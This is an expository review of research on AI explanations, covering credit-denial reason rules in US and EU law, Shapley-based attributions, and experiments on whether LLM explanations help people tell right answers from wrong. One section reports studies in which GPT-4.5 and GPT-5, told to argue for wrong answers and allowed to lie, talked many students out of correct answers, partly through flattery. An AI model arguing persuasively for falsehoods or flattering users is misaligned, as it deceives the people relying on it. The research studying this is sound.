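Ayonrinde and Jaburi first set conditions for a valid explanation of this kind. It must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their "virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list draws on several philosophical traditions and includes fit to the data, consistency, the ability to connect separate observations, and appeal to general laws. They consider three virtues most important for choosing between rivals:

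- **Simplicity:** the explanation refers to few entities, or takes little information to state.
- **Fruitfulness:** it gives a high probability to data that nobody had when the explanation was written.
- **Being hard to vary:** nobody can improve it with a small patch.

They define the last of these with the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Suppose an account of how a network adds numbers has a complexity of 100 bits and gives the data a log-probability of −40 bits, for a score of −140. Someone adds an exception that costs 15 bits. If the log-probability rises to −34, the score drops to −34 − 115 = −149 and the exception isn't worth having. If it rises to −20, the score improves to −135 and the patched version is better.

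To choose between the rival mechanisms, researchers would compare their complexity, check whether either needs exceptions, and test which better predicts the results of new experiments on the network. The experiments should usually count most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and training doesn't always produce a simple mechanism, as Claude's mixture of calculation and lookup for 36 + 59 shows. If two accounts are inconsistent, some experiment should distinguish them, even if nobody has thought of it yet.

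### The US duty to give principal reasons

Explanations of credit decisions are a good test of whether purpose can settle these choices, because lawmakers have said what the explanations are for. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the principal reasons or say that they can ask for them. In a circular it has since withdrawn, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described two purposes for these notices: to help prevent and identify discrimination, and to teach applicants how to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal didn't change the lender's duty.

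The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, and must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. The lender therefore can't give a plausible reason that the model never used.

The interpretation sets a lower standard for what the applicant learns. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Yet Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history in which consumers were expected to benefit from knowing that the problem was "their short residence in the area". The interpretation also sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four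 are unlikely to help, and it requires no particular method for choosing them.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed such a method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They start with a model that scores each applicant by the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. To explain a decision, they choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and divide the difference between that applicant's score and the declined applicant's score among factors such as late payments and income. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

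When one factor's effect depends on another, the method averages over the orders in which the factors could change. With two factors, where D marks the declined applicant's values and A the reference applicant's, the first factor's share is

E₁ = ½ {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way is equivalent to using a test of their general form. The test replaces different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, and measures the correlation between the fall in the score and the share of the notice's reasons in each group.

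The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose each late payment adds 1 to the log-odds and each percentage point of credit in use adds 0.03. The applicant has four late payments and uses 80% of her credit limit. Compared with someone who has no late payments and uses 20%, her late payments account for 4.0 of the difference and her credit use for 1.8. Compared with someone who only just qualified, with three late payments and 30% in use, the figures are 1.0 and 1.5, so her credit use is now the main reason, although the model and her application are the same.

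Both divisions add up exactly. But as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, exact addition doesn't show that the reference was appropriate. It also doesn't show which field to name when several are grouped together. For example, a large share for "revolving credit" could come from high use, a high balance or a low limit.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. Lenders commonly use a very strong applicant, but they also suggest an applicant with median values, or the closest point at which the lender would have approved this applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the application fell short and help the applicant do better. One of the CFPB's two example methods supports this choice, since it uses the average scores of applicants at or just above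 the passing mark. The other uses the average scores of all applicants, so the notice's purpose is a reason to choose a reference near the threshold, but the rule doesn't require it.

Purpose gives less guidance about factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds only when they occur together. A delinquency (an overdue debt) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

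| Factor | Share under Nair and colleagues' method | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If the credit use figure is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

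Ranking factors by what each would change alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero, just as "dreadful" did while "awful" was still in the review. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. In their example, a notice with four reasons could name every factor and avoid the dispute, but if an applicant had more problems than the notice could fit, the reasons listed would still depend on the lender's choice.

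### The EU right to an intelligible explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should get at least the personal data used, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought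 Dun & Bradstreet should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which means the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, because the right exists mainly to let people give their views on a decision and contest it. A complex formula alone isn't enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, even if it is accurate. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the result given to CK, the company would have to explain the difference.

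The judgment requires an explanation that lets CK understand which of her personal data the system used. It suggests that the Vienna court could accept a description of how far different data would have changed the result. It doesn't specify which changes to describe, how many, or what to do about factors that matter only in combination. A company could still choose a true statement that gives the customer little she can use to challenge the decision.

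CK may also be unable to check the explanation herself. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she can see. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the protected material. Austria can't bar access to trade secrets as a general rule, because EU law requires a decision in each case.

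### One refusal, two acceptable explanations

These rules leave lenders a lot of choice in what to tell the applicant with the delinquency and the inquiries. Suppose her log-odds are 3.5 above the limit for approval. Under the US rule, a lender could use Nair and colleagues' method and name the delinquency and the inquiries. She would have to correct both to qualify, since correcting the delinquency alone would lower her log-odds by only 3. Under the EU rule, a lender could list the data it used and add that she would have qualified with lower credit use, which would lower her log-odds by 4. Both explanations are accurate, but she would check different parts of her record depending on which one she received.

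Always naming whatever the applicant can most easily change would serve the educational purpose, but it could hide discrimination, as with the bank that didn't mention an applicant's sex. Both rules protect against that to some extent. The US rule would require the bank to name her sex if it was a principal reason, and the EU rule requires that she be able to understand that the system used it. Neither rule specifies how to rank two legitimate reasons that act together.

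Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a test of faithfulness also report and justify the choices behind it. A lender would do better still to make those choices before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try several references and ways of dividing joint effects, then send the applicant whichever accurate explanation is hardest to contest.

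## Do explanations help readers when the answer is wrong?

The main objection to judging an explanation by whether it leads readers to its author's conclusion is that a successful explanation of a wrong conclusion spreads the error. For example, an applicant who receives a convincing explanation of a refusal may never find out that the refusal was a mistake. The model readers in Pal and colleagues' experiment often agreed on wrong answers. To find out whether people make the same mistake, researchers have to show them both right and wrong answers and count separately how often they accept each.

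### Answers that readers can't check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

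Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided explanation. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after the answers had been given. For the one-sided explanation, it was told to explain why the answer was correct. For the two-sided one, it was told to give reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

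| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates for right answers, such as 76.0% for the chain of thought.)

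One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call both "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that both raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That description fits the one-sided explanations but not the chains of thought.

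The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For people who saw only the answer, it was 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the chain of thought and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, but by these figures every kind of explanation reduced it. They suggest that false trust was highest with the answer alone because people with little knowledge couldn't judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but it would mean the explanations helped them.

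They also say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But the summary also did both, by smaller margins.

None of these comparisons is very secure. The results section reports no significance tests, and each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. Two groups would have to differ by about 13 or 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if each person's judgements tend to go the same way. The increases in accepted right answers with the chain of thought and the one-sided explanation are about that large. The differences in accepted wrong answers are smaller, and people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. So the study is modest evidence that these explanations help people recognise right answers, but it can't show which kind best protects them from wrong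 ones.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the chains of thought, although the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had no part in producing the answers. Participants judged answers less accurately when they found a chain of thought helpful. In those cases they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers with unhelpful chains of thought were wrong, so a confusing text may have been a useful warning.

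Before seeing the model's answer, participants said how well they knew each problem. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, they did best with the two-sided explanation (64.0% of judgements correct, against 47.4% with the answer alone). On problems they said they couldn't solve, they did slightly better with the chain of thought (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%). On problems where they knew the answer straight away, they did best with no explanation (80.0%). These subgroups are smaller still, so the ranking of explanations within each could easily change if the study were repeated.

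### More reliance, but no better decisions

A larger experiment gives better evidence that explanations can increase acceptance without improving judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people 20 cases each. Each case was a table of facts about a person, with GPT-4o's prediction of whether that person earned more than a certain amount or would pass a course. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a prose explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The predictions were right about 70% of the time, and participants learned after each decision whether it was right.

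The explanations didn't significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions (p = 0.44), but they had a small effect on how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues found evidence that people followed it more often with an explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the style of explanation became more persuasive, but their main test didn't show that. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

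One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that participants could already see the facts. An explanation that a student will fail because of many absences and little study time draws attention to two rows of the table but adds no information. Models' explanations of similar census cases did help other models predict the explained model's next answer, but predicting an answer is different from judging whether it is correct.

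According to Palod and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was correct. A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others found the same for language models' explanations, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. Sources give readers something to check outside the explanation, and readers can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject.

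### An assistant that argues for the wrong answer

The wrong answers in these two experiments were the models' own mistakes. Explanations designed to mislead might do more damage. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues as evidence that adversarial explanations can persuade people more than accurate explanations or no explanation.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people the chance to learn that an assistant was unreliable. They mainly measured the share of people who adopted the answer the assistant argued for, which is almost exactly the reader-based standard.

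In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had been unsure, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right all four times, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times.

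The 61% who switched include students who moved to a correct answer, since the model argued for the right answer with about half of them. The students were also unsure enough that many would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that a person with confidence c in an answer, from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − c) / 2. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. The actual rate was significantly higher, by about 21 points, even though students who had seen the model fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

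The third experiment directly measures how often students are persuaded of a wrong answer. For each of the 420 students, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a message that called the wrong answer correct, without giving reasons. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

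| First four questions | After a conversation | After a bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, student told the correct answers | 67% | 25% |
| Assistant wrong, student told the correct answers | 21% | 6% |
| Assistant right, student not told | 38% | 19% |
| Assistant wrong, student not told | 48% | 16% |

Overall, the assistant talked 42% of students out of a right answer in conversation, but only 17% when it simply stated the wrong answer. The arguments therefore did more harm than the wrong answer alone, though other parts of the conversation may explain some of the difference. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments, but Jones and colleagues warn that they didn't test whether it caused people to agree.

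Students who learned the correct answers became warier of an assistant that had been wrong. Students who didn't learn them were not clearly warier after four false arguments than after four true ones, as the gap between 48% and 38% isn't statistically significant. In ordinary use, people often ask about things they don't know and never find out whether the reply was right.

Jones and colleagues pooled the trials in which the assistant's record couldn't distort the comparison, and found that the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident the person was at the start. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, models were only about 1 point more successful when they argued for the truth. When people were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points. However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The people who most need an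 explanation are usually unsure, and with them models argued for false answers almost as successfully as for true ones.

In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser instead of GPT-5. In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded their partners 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Arguing for the truth was therefore a 32-point advantage for people and a 15-point advantage for GPT-5. The difference between these advantages wasn't significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if a skilled explainer can make a good case for anything. If so, a reader can conclude less from finding a case convincing when the explainer is more skilled.

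These experiments are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. The model was told to persuade and allowed to lie, it could answer objections, and participants earned nothing for being right. Someone reading a single honest explanation might be harder to mislead.

### Showing the case against

One remedy is to give readers the arguments both for and against an answer. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers list.

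The objections may not help much if the reader can't assess them. Palod and colleagues print a two-sided explanation of an integral that the model correctly evaluated as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer lists possible mistakes, such as taking an intermediate integral to be −1 instead of 1, which would give π²/4 + 2. The model hadn't made that mistake, and the objections include no claim that it had. Only readers who can do the integral can tell whether the warning applies, and they don't need it.

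Arguments for and against an answer can make people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers to 100 everyday questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The questions came from the benchmarks Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and each had the benchmark's correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that people often share bedrooms.

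The table shows how much higher people rated the correct answers than the wrong ones, calculated from the average ratings.

| Arguments shown | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Without arguments, people could easily tell correct answers from wrong ones. Every kind of argument, including two-sided ones, narrowed the gap between their ratings. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones, from 4.35 to 3.91 on CommonsenseQA. Palta and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when a model argued that something obvious was plausible.

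The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so part of the change may be due to differences between the two groups of participants. A lower rating isn't necessarily an error either, because people do share bedrooms. But the results are a reason to doubt that two-sided explanations help everyone. Without help, Palod and colleagues' participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones (a difference of 6.2 points), so the arguments could do little harm to their judgement. People judging everyday situations already judged well, and the arguments gave them reasons to doubt their judgement.

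How often the AI system is right also matters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied 192 people using difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 answered correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Because the model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, a small loss of accuracy on the rest can cancel a larger gain on that quarter. For example, if the arguments corrected 9 of every 100 judgements about wrong answers and spoiled 3 of every 100 about right ones, the gain per 100 judgements overall would be 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and the loss would be 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so total accuracy wouldn't change.

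Checking an answer elsewhere doesn't always help. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Repairing the reader-based standard

A defender of the reader-based standard can reply that these experiments count the wrong thing as success. A good explanation shouldn't bring readers to whatever its author concluded. It should lead them to accept the conclusion if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Palod and colleagues credit Schemmer and colleagues with an early proposal to measure the two separately. A simple score is

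discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The value of an explanation is then how much it improves readers' discrimination. In Palod and colleagues' study, the chain of thought raises discrimination from 6.2 to 21.0 points, a gain of 14.8. The gain is 14.6 points for the two-sided explanation, 9.8 for the one-sided explanation and 8.8 for the summary. An explanation that makes people 10 points more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong, adds nothing by this measure. The original standard would have rewarded it, so the new measure is a clear improvement.

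It is also better than counting false trust alone. Palod and colleagues point out that someone who rejects every answer has the least false trust but gets no use from the system.

Even if an explanation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, it may not be worth reading. Suppose that a system is right 75% of the time and that people accept its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues measured. With the chain of thought, they would judge (0.75 × 75.0) + (0.25 × 46.0) ≈ 67.8% of answers correctly. With the two-sided explanation, they would judge (0.75 × 67.7) + (0.25 × 53.1) ≈ 64.1% correctly. Someone who accepted every answer without reading any explanation would be right 75% of the time. Readers might accept more answers if they knew the system was usually right, but Recchia and colleagues think every method of checking AI systems should be compared with simple deference.

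Deferring to the system looks worse if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose accepting a wrong drug dose is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, so the first counts as 3 points of harm and the second as 1. Out of 100 answers from the same system, 25 are wrong, so accepting all of them gives 25 × 3 = 75 points, and rejecting all of them also gives 75. People who see only the answer would reject about 30 right answers and accept about 13.6 wrong ones, for a total of about 70 points. With either the chain of thought or the two-sided explanation, the total falls to about 59. If the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, reading the same explanations would be a waste of time.

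### What the repair concedes to correctness

Researchers can apply the repaired standard only if they know which answers are right. The original standard didn't require this, which made it attractive for problems that nobody has solved. Researchers now have to test a kind of explanation on problems with known answers and hope that it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones equally well on unsolved problems.

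The repair also reverses the result for many individual explanations. The explanation with the misread age fails by the original standard when a reader who has the patient note rejects its answer of 75. It succeeds by the repaired standard because it showed the age the model used. A less detailed explanation might have persuaded the reader to accept 75.

But the concession covers only the correctness of the answer. The explanation can still be false or empty. Readers who trusted only the sensible-looking highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example would get a perfect score, but a green or red light would serve them equally well. A false step can also help people accept a right answer. The claim that weight always cancels might do this in the case of the man who weighs 72 kg. Some falsehoods are harmless simplifications, but we can't use the score to tell them from this one. Testing a student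 on a patient of a different weight would show the difference, although it would measure what the student learned rather than whether they accepted the answer.

A defender could instead keep the original standard but apply it only after someone has checked both the answer and the steps. This suits a textbook, because the author can check them before any student reads it, and the text should then lead readers to the author's conclusion. It doesn't suit a pharmacist looking at a dose that a model has just calculated, because the pharmacist has to do the checking.

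## Does an explanation that works for one reader work for another?

The true and faithful explanation of the kidney calculation would work for a pharmacist but not for the patient whose lab report used other units. Saying that an explanation works for "new readers" therefore means little without describing those readers. Researchers have studied small language models, adults with different levels of schooling, people trying to follow a chain of thought, and chess grandmasters, and what suited one group didn't always suit another.

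### Weaker models as readers

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies legibility, or how easily a reader, especially a weaker one, can follow and use a reasoning text. A developer may want a small, cheap model to check a powerful model's work or learn from it, which is possible only if the small model can follow the reasoning.

They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models with public weights answering competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the first three sentences of a correct chain of thought, then the first six, and so on. Each time, the small model continued the reasoning and gave an answer. Transfer utility is how often these answers were right, averaged over the length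 of the chain of thought.

Suppose two explanations of the kidney calculation each have 12 sentences, and a small model reads the first 3, 6, 9 and then all 12. The first explanation gives the formula in its fourth sentence. The small model fails with three sentences but succeeds with every longer portion, so the transfer utility is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The second explanation spends nine sentences on the patient's history before giving the formula, so the small model succeeds only with the full text and the transfer utility is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. A reader who finishes either text gets the right answer, but the first becomes useful much earlier. The real calculation divides each text into 50 parts and fills in values between the tested portions.

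| Author of the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

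GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th of 12. On the mathematics problems, its reasoning had a transfer utility of 0.347, compared with 0.600 for Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning.

A model's accuracy appears to be a poor guide to how much its reasoning will help a weaker reader. Roytburg and colleagues make a stronger claim. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and write that the highest-performing models rank lowest. This is too strong, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 do well on both, and the figures in the table give a rank correlation of only about −0.17. The interval reported for the correlation, −0.42 to −0.36, is also far too narrow for a sample of 12 models.

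Longer texts tend to score better, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 5,716 tokens, roughly 4,000 words, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which still correlated with the original at 0.73 after the researchers statistically removed the effect of length. Leaked answers don't explain the ranking either, since it correlated with the original at 0.84 on average when the researchers used only the text before the answer first appeared.

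A second score measures how widely the points of first success are spread. It is 100% if small models first succeed equally often at every stage, and 0% if they always first succeed at the same stage. Roytburg and colleagues use this score to penalise models that put the answer in the first line or hold back the crucial step until the end. However, they calculate the spread across many texts, so a high score doesn't mean that any single explanation is evenly paced. A model could get a high score even if each text had one sudden revelation, as long as it came at a different point each time.

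### What stable rankings leave open

The choice of small model made little difference to the ranking of authors. Rankings based on Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.90, although Phi is generally more capable. A stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, gave rankings that correlated with both of these at 0.80 to 0.96. Still stronger readers, tested on a subset of the problems, gave rankings that correlated with Phi's at 0.74 to 0.93. So if one model's reasoning generally helps a reader more than another's, it will probably help other model readers more too.

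Readers who rank authors the same way may still succeed with different explanations. Suppose two authors each write 100 explanations, and two readers each succeed with 60 of the first author's and 40 of the second's. Both readers rank the first author higher, but as few as 20 of that author's explanations may work for both. A stable ranking helps a developer choose which model should write explanations, but a patient can't use it to predict whether a particular explanation will make sense.

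It is even weaker evidence about people, because all the readers were language models, which can process 4,000 words about one logic puzzle without getting bored or losing their place. The models may also fill gaps in the same way as each other, as Pal and colleagues' readers may have done. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility could be different for people, which they didn't test.

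Even one reader may need different things from an explanation for different tasks. In another experiment, Phi read complete solutions and judged whether they were fully correct. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, it caught 73.0% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong solutions but only 34.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's, in line with the ranking for transfer utility. On the science questions, Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning again had the highest transfer utility, but Phi caught none of its wrong solutions. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can recheck arithmetic but can't verify scientific facts it doesn't know. An author whose correct explanations help a reader most may therefore write wrong ones that the reader can't detect.

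### Writing for a particular audience

Human writers usually handle differences between readers by choosing an audience. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could tailor explanations to a given audience. They assembled 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and asked the model to write separate explanations for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

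In the first study, people acting as educators judged which level each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level. The explanations covered 400 questions, and three people judged each explanation. The majority verdict matched the intended level about 50% of the time. Labeling every explanation as high-school level would have matched a third of the time. For 40 questions, the researchers also searched the web by hand for an explanation at each level, and 79% of these matched. These explanations had an advantage, since two of the researchers had selected and discussed them with the level in mind.

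GPT-4 did write longer explanations with more uncommon words for more educated readers. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where a higher score means an easier text, the averages were 53.8 for elementary school, 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduate school. But scores within each level had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so scores for the three levels overlapped heavily, and many texts at every level fell between high-school and college difficulty.

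The second study used readers from the intended audiences. They were adults whose education had ended at elementary school or high school, or who had graduate degrees in physics or psychology. They said whether an explanation introduced a concept new to them and, if so, whether they could connect it to something they already knew. Joshi and colleagues counted an explanation as informative only if both answers were yes. Readers who found nothing new received the explanation for the next level up, and readers who couldn't make the connection received the one for the next level down.

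GPT-4's explanations were informative about 20% less often, in relative terms, than the hand-picked ones, and the gap was larger for more educated readers. For physics graduates, only 19% of the questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for graduates.

That figure is low even though the second study used only GPT-4 explanations that people in the first study had judged suitable for the intended level. Their judgement of what would suit graduates was evidently a poor guide to what would tell graduates anything new. The questions may be part of the reason, since the researchers had removed specialised ones and a physicist may already know the answers to the rest. But the hand-picked explanations did better on the same questions, so the explanations must also have mattered.

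Joshi and colleagues tested an old model, and newer ones may adapt better. Their readers reported what they had learned but did not have to demonstrate it, and someone who feels that a new concept fits in may still have misunderstood it.

### Following a model's reasoning

People may read a chain of thought to find out how the model solved a problem. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well people can do this, using school-level mathematics problems that the participants could have solved themselves.

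Researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B reason through 15 problems. To test whether a target sentence in the reasoning depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, left the others in place and had the model write the target sentence again. If its meaning changed, it depended on the deleted sentence. They then gave 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, 50 questions with four options each. In each question, exactly one option was a sentence whose deletion had changed the target sentence. Participants also saw how the changed version began.

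One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option is an earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option is the seemingly empty remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model instead discussed what it should find first.

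Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, nor did people already familiar with reasoning texts. Agreement among participants was unreliable, as it was among models. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was right only 40% of the time.

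People's accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% for Qwen3-32B's. The second figure is below chance, so something in Qwen's text seems to have drawn people towards wrong options.

However, the test defines dependence narrowly. In the example about James, the 60 metres also appears in the problem, so the model didn't need the sentence that repeated it. The same difficulty arose with "dreadful" and "awful" in the film review. A participant who chose the sentence with the facts would have been wrong about the effect of deleting it but right that it supported the target sentence. A change in the next sentence also doesn't mean that the final answer would change. The results are good evidence that people can't predict the effect of small deletions, which should worry an auditor more than a student, but they don't show that people can't follow the mathematics.

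Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how easy reasoning texts are for people to follow with how useful they are for training models. The questions were about which facts about a person were true at the same time, such as which job someone had while belonging to a certain club. The researchers used four kinds of reasoning text: DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, its post-hoc explanations based on them, and texts that a program assembled from the relevant facts. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind from 1 to 5.

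| Reasoning text | "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought | 3.46 |
| Summary | 4.54 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.28 |
| Program's text | 4.84 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but they look more like averages.) People also found DeepSeek-R1's text much more mentally demanding than the program's (4.65 against 2.31).

The researchers then trained four small models on the same kinds of text. Three of the four answered new questions most accurately after training on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, which people had rated worst. Training on the program's texts, which people had rated best, gave some of the weakest results.

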